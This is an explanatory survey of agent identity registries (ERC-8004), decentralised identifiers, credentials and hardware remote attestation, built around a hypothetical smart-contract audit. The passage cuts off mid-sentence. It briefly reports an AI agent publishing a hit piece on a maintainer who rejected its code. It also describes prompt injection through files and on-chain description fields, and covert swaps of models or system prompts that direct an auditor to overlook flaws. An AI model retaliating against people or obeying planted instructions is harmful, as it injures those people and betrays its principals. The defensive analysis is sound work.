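# Identity, code attestation and reputation for autonomous AI agents

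## The problem of trusting an unknown agent

An autonomous AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions without anyone approving each one. These agents search the web, write code, place orders and make payments, and they may deal with strangers, including other agents. Identity, code attestation and reputation are three groups of methods for learning about an unknown agent before dealing with it. Identity methods give an agent a name that others cannot forge. Code attestation provides evidence about which program the agent runs. Reputation systems gather and weigh reports of its past conduct. All three can also help find the person or company responsible when something goes wrong.

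Technical standards already let agents from different organisations exchange messages and payments, but they do not establish whether an agent should trust the one it is dealing with. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in a study of ERC-8004, the public agent registries that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

### An audit for hire

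Suppose a firm offers a financial service whose central program is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money by fixed rules. The contract holds $10 million of customers' money. Before the firm releases a new version, it wants an outside auditor to look for security flaws, and it leaves the choice to its purchasing agent.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses an invented scenario to argue that a good debugging record is weak evidence of skill at auditing. Two agents bid for a job from a purchasing agent that has never dealt with either of them. Alpha has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Beta is newer and has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate. It has also completed 30 security audits that human experts reviewed,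 with an 85% success rate.

An auditor that misses a flaw leaves the money open to theft, and a dishonest auditor could find the flaw, report nothing and take the money itself. Transfers on a blockchain are generally irreversible, so the firm could not count on recovering stolen money.

Before the percentages mean much, the purchasing agent has to answer four questions about each bidder:

- Which agent is this? The bidder may or may not be the one that earned the record under that name.
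- What code does it run? This includes the model, and the instructions and tools around it.
- How has it behaved before? Here the purchasing agent needs to know what kind of work the bidder did and who checked it.
- Who answers for it? Some person or company has to explain a failure, repair it or pay.

Others have divided the problem in nearly the same way. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with an algorithmic fingerprint (the code), a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity and a delegation that ties the agent to a responsible human. Their behavioural fingerprint covers less than the question about past behaviour. It compares the agent's performance at runtime with what the declared model should produce, to catch a swapped model, whereas the firm also wants to know whether the earlier audits were any good. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*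 (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should bind together more elements: its operator, the network address at which it takes requests, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. The additions mostly concern permission, and they belong with the question of who answers for the agent because somebody has to grant that permission.

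### Why one answer does not supply the others

An agent can keep the same name while its code and operator remain unknown to others. In February 2026 an agent with the GitHub account "MJ Rathbun" published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. According to Shambaugh's post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the operator later said that the agent had run on several models from several providers. The agent could also edit the file that described its personality. The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh could not verify the story.

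A good record does not guarantee that the code is still the same. The software package postmark-mcp connected AI assistants to an e-mail service. It was a tool, not an agent, but an agent could fail its users in the same way. Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, reports that 15 versions worked flawlessly and that developers recommended it to their teams. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, contained one added line that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to an outside server. The e-mail company Postmark had no part in it; the attacker had used its name. The earlier versions' good record was evidence about those versions only. Ramil and colleagues describe an equivalent attack by an agent's operator, who registers a valid identity, collects good ratings and then secretly swaps the model.

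Even if the purchasing agent knows exactly what Beta runs, it does not know whether Beta is good at finding flaws. It also does not know how Beta will behave on this job, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) stresses. The paper also points to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and then treats as an instruction. An auditor is exposed to this because its work consists of reading other people's files.

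Knowing which company is responsible is also not enough to identify the agent. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that programs send to gain access to a service). If twenty of a company's agents share one key, an investigator can use the log to identify the company, but not which of the twenty took the job or which version of the software that agent was running.

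### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most of the technical answers to these questions rest on two tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If Beta's operator publishes the hash of its program, anyone who later receives a copy can compute the copy's hash and compare it with the published one.

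That comparison checks only the copy and does not show that Beta runs the same program on its own machine. A dishonest operator can post the hash of a good program while running a bad one. A hash also does not show what the program does.

A digital signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. The signer first generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which it hands out freely. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, and the reverse is infeasible. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes

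$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$$

and sends the signature σ along with the message. The recipient then computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns "valid" only if the matching private key produced σ for exactly this message. If someone changes the price in Beta's signed bid, the check fails. The recipient never needs to see the private key.

The signature shows the purchasing agent that whoever holds Beta's private key approved this bid, but not who holds the key. If a thief copies the key or the operator sells it, the signatures look exactly as they did before.

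### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, or nodes, without a central owner. Users send signed transactions, and the nodes agree on which ones to accept and in what order, then store them in blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link, which the other nodes can detect. Anyone can read the whole record on a public blockchain. The sender pays a fee for each entry, known on Ethereum as gas.

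A smart contract is a program stored on such a chain. The nodes execute it and check one another's results, so users can see that the published code is the code that runs. The firm's contract can therefore hold $10 million without customers having to trust the firm's servers.

An auditing agent does not automatically provide this assurance. A language model is far too large for every node to rerun, so Beta runs on an ordinary computer that somebody controls, and the chain holds at most a record about Beta. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. Special hardware and certain mathematical proofs can reduce this uncertainty, but they have drawbacks.

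Anyone can create an account on a public blockchain without registration or identification, since an account needs little more than a new pair of keys. The nodes can also accept an entry as valid without checking whether its content is true. If a reviewer writes that Beta found four serious flaws, the chain shows who signed the statement and when, but not whether there were any flaws.

### Models, agents and the people behind them

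The word "agent" is often used to mean "model", but the difference matters for identity. A model is what training produces, chiefly a file of numbers called weights. An agent is a model together with its standing instructions, memory, tools and credentials. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, and an operator can switch an agent to a different model, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done. A hash of the weights therefore identifies only one component of an agent. Two agents with identical weights can have different tools and instructions, and one may be honest while the other steals.

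*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a still finer division by attaching identifiers to instances, each roughly one user's session with its own history. It does this because two sessions of the same system can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one. If Beta handles forty audits at once, a complaint about one audit concerns a single instance, but the rating will probably apply to Beta as a whole.

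The agent has an operator, who runs it and can change or stop it, and a principal, on whose behalf it acts. These may be the same party. If the firm in the example rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor that hosts it, the vendor is the operator and the firm is the principal. The company that trained the model may be neither, and may know nothing about the audit. When Beta fails, they can all blame one another, which is one reason to write down the roles in advance.

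### Why methods made for people fit badly

Checks on people take for granted that a person has one body, changes slowly and cannot easily start again under a new name. Otsuka and colleagues note that human authentication ultimately rests on something the person is, has or knows. An agent has no body to examine, and anyone who copies its files and keys gets a second agent with the same possessions and knowledge. No cryptographic test distinguishes the copies unless something ties one of them to particular hardware.

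Familiar digital checks, several of which Chan and colleagues review in a 2024 paper, were not made for the task either. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website sets to keep out bots, detects non-humans but does not tell one from another. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but does not separate the agents that a single user runs. API tokens belong to a user or device and do not follow an agent from one service to the next. Chan and colleagues prefer to compare an agent's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular machine to its maintenance and incident history. The comparison is helpful but limited, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, can be copied within a minute, and its main components can be replaced between two jobs without anyone noticing.

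One good trial run proves less about an agent than about ordinary software. Ordinary software can also change overnight, but engineers can usually test a fixed version and expect the same result the next day. Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal, while Ramil and colleagues base a layer of their framework on it. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a single answer from Beta reveals little about which model produced it, but a shift across many answers could still reveal that the model had been swapped, if somebody collects enough of them under similar conditions.

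The number of agents makes the problem worse, because registering a new name takes almost no money or effort. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz found 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per owner, and no limit on how fast a script could register more. The platform had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, a Wiz researcher wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found a single transaction that had registered 182 agents. Bulk registration has innocent uses, since some platforms register agents and then transfer them to customers. For the purchasing agent, though, it means that thirty satisfied clients could all be names belonging to Beta's operator, and that an auditor with no history could be one that failed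 last month under another name.

Law is of limited help when nobody knows whom to pursue. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, so a claim for damages has to reach a person or a company. They compare the link between an agent and its operator to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. An intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only to authorised parties, for instance when a case goes to court.

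Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles, which seems too strong. Their own report describes how the payments company Block already uses existing standards for identifying software processes to run its agents, and signatures work the same way whether a person or an agent holds the key. Contracts still work too. For an audit with $10 million at stake, a firm might insist on a known security company, a written agreement and proof of insurance, and treat the agent as that company's tool. Such arrangements become too slow and costly when a purchasing agent buys hundreds of small services a day from sellers it may never deal with again.

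## Giving an agent an identity

To connect Beta's bid with Beta's thirty audits, the purchasing agent must find the same name on both and check that the bidder has a right to use it. Digital signatures make that check fairly easy. It is harder to decide what the name refers to and who can issue or withdraw it, and existing designs differ mostly on those points.

### What the name refers to

The name could refer to Beta's model, the product its operator sells, one run of that product, or the key that signs its bids. Agents started from the same release share a model hash, so Ramil and colleagues class the hash as a partial identifier, an attribute that reduces the number of possible agents but doesn't identify a single one. A product name is too broad for a complaint about a single job.

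Chan and colleagues proposed instance identifiers for such cases in 2024. They define an instance by a context window (the text a model has in front of it when it produces its next output) and the user who started it. A continuous chat session is one instance, and regenerating an answer creates another. This definition leaves out memory, but an appendix offers a more general version that includes it. If an auditing agent works for weeks and keeps notes between jobs, somebody still has to decide where one instance ends.

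The proposed ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, either random or encoding something such as the time the instance started. The attributes are any other information that might help a stranger, such as the deployer's name, certifications, test results and earlier incidents. An attribute can apply to one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions, so the ID has to specify which of these an incident relates to. The ID can also record which instance created which. If someone tells an instance to run an influence campaign, it might start a new instance for each target, and an investigator who catches one could use this record to trace it back to the original.

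The link to a legally responsible person is a separate function, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

An ID is useful only to a relying party, meaning whoever uses it to decide whether to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for relying on one:

- The ID has arrived unaltered.
- Its claimed author really wrote it.
- It belongs to the instance presenting it.
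- The author deserves trust.

Ordinary web encryption protects an ID in transit, and the signature of the ID's author exposes a forged one. An attacker can still present a genuine ID with a different instance, which the authors call instance spoofing. Preventing this requires binding the ID to the instance's own outputs, and the authors suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for attaching signed claims of origin to content. No cryptographic method meets the fourth condition.

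They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Services could slow down requests from instances without an ID, but should not block them.

### How ERC-8004 came about

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) presented it in *ERC-8004* as a trust layer for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for a copy of the standard's contracts on the Filecoin blockchain, lists the authors as De Rossi of the wallet maker MetaMask, Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation, Ellis of Google and a fourth, Erik Reppel of the exchange Coinbase.

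Two superseded drafts are still in circulation, and they describe different systems. In the August 2025 version, an agent consisted of a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and a file at a fixed path on the domain described the agent. Everyone had to register, including clients who only wanted to leave feedback. The contract did not check whether a registrant controlled the domain. The authors left that check to users to avoid depending on an oracle network, a service that reports outside facts to a blockchain. Anyone could therefore have registered a bank's domain, and users would have noticed only if they opened the bank's own file and found no matching entry.

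A later draft on Ethereum's proposals site replaced the domain with a transferable token and dropped registration for clients. Its description file listed the agent's payment address under "endpoints", with no proof that the owner controlled the address. The deployed contracts require that proof, and the list is now called "services".

The contracts went live on 29 January 2026. More than 10,000 agents had already registered on a test network, according to Crapis's launch announcement, reproduced by Live Bitcoin News. 0G Labs (2026), a company that put the same contracts on its own chain, still described the standard as a draft in July, so its text may change again. The steps below follow the deployed version, as described by Xiong and colleagues and in *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) by Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company.

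### Registering an agent, step by step

Beta's operator registers it by sending one transaction to the Identity Registry, a smart contract. The contract creates, or "mints", a token under ERC-721, the standard behind most digital collectibles. It records the sender's account as the token's owner and gives the token the next free number, called the agentId. The operator can supply the location of a description file when registering or add it later. On Ethereum, 53% of tokens still had no file location in May 2026.

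The agent's full identifier combines the number with the place where it was issued:

$$a = \langle \text{eip155} : \text{chainId} : \text{registry},\ \text{agentId} \rangle$$

Here eip155 stands for the family of Ethereum-compatible chains, chainId identifies one of them, and registry is the address of the contract. Suppose Beta is agent 22 on Ethereum, whose chain ID is 1. Agent 22 on Base, whose chain ID is 8453, is a separate entry and may well belong to someone else. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) gives the same registry address, beginning 0x8004, for Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain. But anyone can deploy a copy of the contract elsewhere and mint another agent 22 there. Chain.Love's copy on Filecoin, for example, has its own addresses. A relying party therefore has to compare the whole identifier.

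The description file, or registration file, is a structured text file outside the contract. Its main fields are:

- a type, which marks the file as an ERC-8004 registration;
- a name, a description and an image;
- services, the addresses at which others can reach the agent, with the protocol for each;
- registrations, the agent's numbers on this and any other chain;
- supportedTrust, the kinds of evidence the agent offers, such as reputation or hardware attestation (if this is empty, the agent uses the registry only to be found);
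- x402Support, a flag for x402, a protocol by which programs pay for web requests.

The registrations field lets a relying party detect an impostor who mints a token and points it at Beta's genuine file, because the file lists number 22 and not the impostor's number. The registry does not verify links to other chains, so a relying party also needs to check that the other token's file links back. If an agent on Base claims to be Beta, the purchasing agent should open the file of Beta's Ethereum token and look for the Base number. Few agents use such links so far. Xiong and colleagues found that 629 of 173,473 registered agents declared registrations on two or more main networks.

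Where the file is stored affects whether tampering can be detected. Changes are detectable if the file is on IPFS, a storage network that derives a file's address from its hash, or if the operator writes it directly into the registry. If the file is at an ordinary web address, the operator can replace it without leaving a trace on the chain. A summary page by Quicknode says that a hash in the token makes the description tamper-evident, but this does not hold for files at ordinary web addresses. On Base, 27% of agents used a web address and only 5% used IPFS. On BNB Chain, 81% had the file written into the registry.

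### The wallet, later changes and transfers

Each agent has an owner address and an agent wallet. The owner holds the token, can change the file's location and can transfer the agent. The wallet belongs to the running agent. Xiong and colleagues describe it as the address for payments, while Quicknode describes it as the address the agent signs with, so in practice an agent may use one key for both.

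The contract first sets the wallet to the owner's address. To change it, the owner submits the new address with a signature from the new wallet's key. This requirement stops Beta's operator from claiming a famous wallet and its payment history. Using separate owner and wallet keys lets the operator keep the owner key offline, or require several people to approve its use, while keeping a less protected wallet key on the server. Quicknode warns that relying parties often check signatures against the owner instead of the wallet. If the wallet field is empty, nobody currently has authority to sign as the agent.

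The owner can point the token to a new file at any time, and the chain keeps every earlier location. If a file is on an ordinary web server, the chain preserves its address but not its text, so Quicknode is too optimistic about such files when it concludes that an observer can reconstruct the description as it stood on any date.

When the token changes hands, the agent keeps its number and ratings, but the contract removes its authorised wallet. Quicknode argues that tokens should be transferable because a company that takes over another company's agent should inherit its history. Removing the wallet stops the previous operator from using its key to act for the agent. It does little against a dishonest buyer, who can authorise a new wallet with one more transaction. The market in used identities is part of the problem of escaping a bad record.

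The owner address does not reliably identify the operator, even without a sale. Xiong and colleagues found an account associated with the platform Nookplot that received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. The Olas project kept 605 tokens in one contract, each linked to a separate service. The registered address may therefore belong to a customer, a platform or a program.

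An operator that owns a web domain can place a file at a reserved path on it, so that a relying party can confirm that whoever controls the domain acknowledges the agent. Xiong and colleagues found a file that could be opened at such a path for only 1.9% of agents on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and practically none on BNB Chain.

The procedure does not test the description. The later draft acknowledges that registration cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or that the agent is not malicious. The description can also contain an attack. A contributor to *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, warned that hostile instructions stored on a chain stay there permanently and affect every agent that reads the field. The token's owner could later point it to a clean file, but an owner who planted the instructions has no reason to do so.

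Chain.Love describes the Identity Registry as upgradeable, which means an authorised account can replace the contract's program while its address and records stay the same. Whoever controls upgrades could in principle add a power to revoke tokens, which qualifies Quicknode's claim that no central administrator can revoke a token once it exists. Whether Beta's name is permanent therefore depends on those people as well as on the blockchain.

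### Identifiers and credentials without a public chain

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. It points to a document that lists the subject's public keys and the addresses of its services. Many systems keep these documents on a blockchain, but the standard does not require one. For example, the did:key method encodes the public key in the name itself, so it needs no registry, while did:web hosts the document on an ordinary web domain.

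A DID says almost nothing about its holder, and verifiable credentials fill the gap. A credential is a signed claim about the holder. Suppose an association of security firms examines Beta and issues a credential that it passed. Beta stores the credential and shows it to the purchasing agent, which takes four steps:

1. It looks up the association's public key and verifies the signature on the credential.
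2. It checks that the credential names Beta's DID.
3. It asks Beta to sign a fresh message, to show that Beta controls that DID.
4. It checks that the credential has neither expired nor been withdrawn.

What remains is the question of whether the association's examination is any good.

A company that owns a domain can name thousands of agents under it without asking anyone each time, and nobody else can use the same domain. Ramil and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that only self-certifying DIDs, whose holders can prove control without a registrar, can give each agent a unique name. They argue that central issuers suit agents badly because operators rapidly copy and retire agents across platforms that share no registrar. Cloud operators already use SPIFFE, a standard that Ramil and colleagues consider a possible layer beneath their design, to give programs short-lived identities.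 SPIFFE identifies the running machine or container, though, and not the model inside it. The case for self-certifying names is better where an operator fears losing its domain or doesn't want to depend on anyone else for its names.

The approaches can also be combined. In the same forum thread, *ERC-8004*, a participant asked for a DID field in the registry and a check that no two agents claimed the same DID. The deployed version lets an operator list a DID among the agent's services but does not check whether another agent has claimed it.

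The designs differ in who has power over a name:

| Design | Who can issue it | Who can withdraw it | Who can block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 token | Anyone with a blockchain account | Nobody at present; an upgrade could change this | Directories can hide it; a web host can remove the file | A network fee for registration and for each change |
| Name under a web domain | The domain's owner | The domain's owner | The registrar or the web host | Domain fee and a server |
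| DID made from a key | Anyone | Nobody; the holder can stop using it | Each relying party, for itself | Almost nothing |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer, by refusing | The issuer's examination |
| Instance ID from a deployer | The company running the agent | The same company | The same company | Storing and protecting the records |

Quicknode (2026) reports that the network fee is highest on Ethereum's main network and far lower on Base and Mantle.

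For an audit with $10 million at stake, the firm would probably want someone to be able to withdraw Beta's name after a theft. An operator that sells to competitors of a large platform may prefer that nobody has that power. Some variants of ERC-8004 allow more control over agents' identities. Concordium, another blockchain, gives each agent a status byte set to either Active or Revoked. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* is a proposed standard that lets anyone set up a separate registry, such as a curated list of agents that hunt for security flaws. The curator of such a list can exclude rivals as well as impostors.

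### Showing different attributes in different places

An agent need not show everyone everything. Ramil and colleagues describe this with the notion of a domain, a setting in which certain attributes have meaning. An agent *x* has, in each domain *d*, a partial identity:

$$\mathrm{parIdent}_d(x) = \{(a, v) : a \in A_d,\ \mathrm{val}_d(a, x) = v\}$$

The set *A_d* contains the attributes that matter in the domain, and val gives the agent's value *v* for an attribute *a*. The function has no value if the attribute does not apply or the agent withholds it.

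In their example, AgentX works in decentralised finance. Its partial identity there contains its DID, its model hash, its response time and the DID of its owner, Alice. A compliance auditor only needs to know that the agent exists and who owns it, so AgentX shows a profile, which is a selection of these attributes containing its own DID and Alice's. AgentX also works in a supply chain, where its attributes include a limit of $50,000 per shipment. Its total identity is the collection of all these partial identities, each labelled with its domain. The labels keep a relying party from, for example, mistaking the shipment limit for a trading limit.

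The scheme hides attributes, but an agent's activity in different domains can still be linked. Every profile has to contain the agent's DID, and AgentX uses the same DID in finance and in the supply chain. Two business partners who compare DIDs can therefore see that they are dealing with the same agent and combine what they know. The agent could use a different DID in each domain, but then a good record in one would no longer count in the other unless the agent revealed that both DIDs were its own.

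Chan and colleagues raise a related difficulty with an agent's standing instructions. These may contain private details about the user and text that disables the model's safeguards, which others would want to know about. An ID could disclose whether such text is present and keep the rest secret. However, the technology cannot stop someone who has learned a user's identity from passing it on.

### Permission to act for someone

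Before Beta accepts the job, it needs to check that the purchasing agent is allowed to spend the firm's money. A name does not show this, so the firm can issue a delegation credential, a signed statement that gives a particular agent certain powers for a certain time.

Ramil and colleagues distinguish delegation from ownership. Ownership links an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation is a temporary right to act. Suppose the firm *F* signs a credential *D* that allows its agent *A* to order security audits for up to $20,000 each between times *t*₀ and *t*₁. The agent then signs an order *m*. Beta should accept the order at time *t* only if

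$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_F, D, \sigma_F) \wedge \mathrm{Verify}(pk_A, m, \sigma_A) \wedge m \in P \wedge t_0 \le t \le t_1$$

where *P* is the set of orders that the credential permits. Beta also has to check that *D* names this agent's key and that the firm has not withdrawn it. A failed check would reveal an order for the wrong service, an order above the limit or an order placed too late.

Beta can check a limit per job from the credential and the order alone. A monthly budget is harder to check, because Beta does not see what the agent has spent with other sellers. Something else, such as the firm's bank or a smart contract that makes the payments, has to keep a running total. If the credential's instructions were vague, for example allowing the agent to hire "a competent auditor", no signature check could establish whether Alpha qualified.

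The credential also does not show why the agent placed the order. If a hostile web page has tricked the purchasing agent into hiring Alpha for $15,000, the order still passes every check. The firm can limit the damage by granting the agent narrow powers for short periods, which are easy to renew.

### What a signature proves

To check that a bidder controls Beta's key, the purchasing agent sends a fresh random message *c* and asks the bidder to sign it. It verifies the signature with the public key in Beta's registration or DID document. The message has to be fresh because otherwise an impostor could replay a signature Beta once gave somebody else. It should also name the purchasing agent and the job. Otherwise an impostor could forward the message to the real Beta, which might sign it as if it came from one of its own customers.

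Like a signed bid, a valid answer does not reveal who holds the key. It also does not show what software produced the answer or whether the sender has permission to make the deal.

A thief who copies the key of Beta's agent wallet can sign bids as Beta and collect payments sent to the wallet. Once the operator notices, it can use the owner key to clear the wallet or authorise a new one. After that, relying parties that look up the current wallet will reject the stolen key, but any that stored the old wallet address will still accept it.

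Messages dated before the discovery are harder to authenticate. The registry shows which wallet was valid at each point in the chain's history, but a signature on a message sent outside the chain does not prove when somebody made it. Even after the key change, the thief can use the stolen key to sign a bid and date it last week. Relying parties can protect themselves by asking for a new signature on a fresh message before acting on an old document.

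Theft of the owner key is worse. The thief can redirect the description file, authorise a wallet and transfer the token, all without touching Beta's servers. Beta's ratings stay attached to the agent number, so the thief takes those over too. Transferring the token clears the wallet, but the thief doesn't need to transfer it. The deployed registry gives the original operator no ordinary way to get the token back.

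Other designs fail differently. With did:key the public key is the name, so an operator whose key has leaked must abandon the name and persuade everyone to accept another. With did:web the operator can keep the name and publish a new key on its domain if it still controls the domain, but anyone who takes over the domain can also publish a new key under that name. A company that issues instance IDs can cancel one, but it could also cancel Beta's by mistake or under pressure.

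Agents can also share a key without any theft. API keys allow this, and so does ERC-8004, because one wallet can give its consent to several agents. When Xiong and colleagues tried to match payments to agents, they left out any payment to a wallet that several agents had declared at the time, because they could not tell which agent had earned the money.

Separate keys for each agent would reduce the confusion, and short-lived keys for each instance would reduce it further, but this would mean more keys to issue and protect.

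## Proving which code an agent runs

The purchasing agent can learn from a published hash which program Beta's operator claims to run, but not which program wrote a bid. Asking Beta for its hash doesn't help, since a different program can return the published string. The purchasing agent could ask for a hash of the program combined with a fresh random number, which would rule out a stored answer. But the operator could keep an unused copy of the claimed program on disk and compute the answer from that.

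So something outside the operator's control has to observe what the machine loads and attest to it. This function is usually built into the processor.

### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access even by the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that cloud companies use to divide a server among customers. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The technology is already widely used. Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks come from infrastructure that uses trusted computing.

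A TEE can also produce signed evidence of what it loaded. Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant party obtains this evidence and checks it. If Beta ran in a TEE, it would go as follows:

1. The hardware hashes the program and its initial settings before the program starts. This hash is the measurement *m*.
2. The purchasing agent sends a random number *n*, known as a nonce.
3. The TEE puts *m*, *n* and a short piece of data *d* chosen by the program into a report, and signs the report with a key that the program and the machine's owner cannot read.
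4. The purchasing agent checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's root key, which the maker publishes. Each certificate is a signed statement that the next key in the chain is genuine.
5. It compares *m* with a reference value, the measurement that the approved program ought to have, and *n* with the number it sent.

In symbols, the purchasing agent accepts the report *R* = (*m*, *n*, *d*) with signature σ only if

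$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{chip}, R, \sigma) \wedge m = m_{ref} \wedge n = n_{sent}$$

and the certificates for the chip's public key are valid. Without the nonce, Beta's operator could run the honest program once, save the report, and send it again months later while running something else.

A virtual machine loads its software in stages, so its measurement usually grows in stages too. Each component hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a protected register:

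$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \parallel H(c_i))$$

Here *c_i* is the *i*-th component and ∥ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. A malicious component that loads late therefore can't erase the hash that an earlier component recorded for it. The hardware measures the first component because no software runs before it.

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, which provides a common vocabulary for these procedures. The attester, here Beta's machine, produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and issues a result for the relying party, here the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent can also act as verifier, or leave that job to a specialised service, which it then has to trust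 as well. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which combines RATS with records of agents' actions, lists some available building blocks, including a 2025 standard format for attestation claims and Project Veraison, a set of open-source verifier components that originated at the chip designer Arm.

If all the checks succeed, the purchasing agent has good evidence that a genuine TEE started the expected program, but no evidence that the program is any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes this point about a funding agency that uses a language model to help score proposals. Attestation can show an unsuccessful applicant that the agency applied the declared model and scoring rules to the unaltered proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but it can't show that the score was fair.

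### Where the reference value comes from

A measurement is only a string of characters until someone links it to a program that people have examined. If Beta's operator supplies the reference value, a match shows that the operator runs the program it promised, but that program could steal.

The most direct remedy is to make the code open source, so that anyone can read it, build the program and compute the measurement a TEE should report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists a public tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected measurement for a virtual machine before it starts.

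A hash can link a running program to its source code only if everyone who builds that source gets the same file. Often they don't, because build tools insert the date, a folder name or a slightly different version of a library, which changes the hash. A reproducible build fixes these inputs so that every copy is identical, bit for bit. A customer who can't read code can then rely on several independent groups that rebuilt the program and got the same hash. Model weights are harder to verify, because nobody can cheaply retrain a large model and get identical numbers. The hash of a weights file can show that the developer released that file, but not how the developer made it.

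When the code is secret, somebody has to inspect it and publish the approved hash. Microsoft does something similar for its own Azure confidential inference service, which, according to Bicakci, publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, runtime software and system prompt.

A public log of approved hashes adds another safeguard. The log's keeper can add entries but can't remove any without others noticing. If customers accept only code whose hash is in the log, an operator can't secretly give one customer a special build, because that build's hash would have to be public. The log would have shown that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was a new program, but someone would still have had to read the code to find the line that copied e-mails.

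Approval also has to expire. If researchers find a flaw in version 3 of Beta's program, an operator could keep running that version, and its genuine hash would still match an outdated list of approved hashes. The relying party therefore needs a current list as well as a fresh nonce.

### What to measure in an agent

An agent consists of more than its model, so its operator can still change any part that a measurement doesn't cover. The table shows what Beta's operator could do with each part if nobody measured it.

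| Part | What an unnoticed swap would allow |
|---|---|
| Program around the model | Skipping checks, copying the customer's files, or passing the job to another system |
| Model weights | Using a cheaper model than the customer pays for, or one with a hidden trigger |
| Adapters (small files that modify a model's weights) | Changing the model's behaviour while the hash of the main weights file stays the same |
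| System prompt | Telling the model to overlook flaws in certain customers' contracts |
| Tools | Replacing a security scanner with one that hides findings or sends them elsewhere |
| Policy on permitted actions | Opening network addresses or payments that the approved version blocks |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests part of this in a simulation. Just before an agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and the hash of the system prompt with the values recorded when the operator set up the agent. If anything differs, the monitor refuses the request. The design identifies a tool by its module and function name, which seems weaker than hashing the tool's file, since an attacker could change the file and keep both names. It doesn't use signed hardware reports, because the monitor and the agent run in the same process and no untrusted party produces the measurement.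 That is reasonable inside one organisation but would not convince anyone outside it.

Many agents send each request to a model company over the internet instead of running the model themselves. The TEE can measure the code that makes the request, including the server address and expected certificate, but not the model's weights. If the company replaces the model, the agent's measurement stays the same. A remote tool poses the same problem unless it runs in its own TEE. And if Beta passes part of an audit to another agent, Beta's report does not cover that agent.

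An agent can also change after launch. If Beta keeps notes between jobs, an attacker who alters the notes can influence the next audit without touching any measured files. An attacker who finds a bug in the program may take control of it while it runs, without changing the launch measurement. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that remote attestation has traditionally focused on the state of a platform, and proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do.

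### Tying a key to the code

A valid report shows that some TEE runs the approved program, but it doesn't show that this TEE wrote Beta's bid. The operator could run the approved program on one machine, only to collect reports, and write the bids on another. To prevent this, the approved program generates a key pair inside the TEE when it starts, and keeps the private key there. It then passes the hash of the public key to the hardware as the data *d*, so that the signed report becomes

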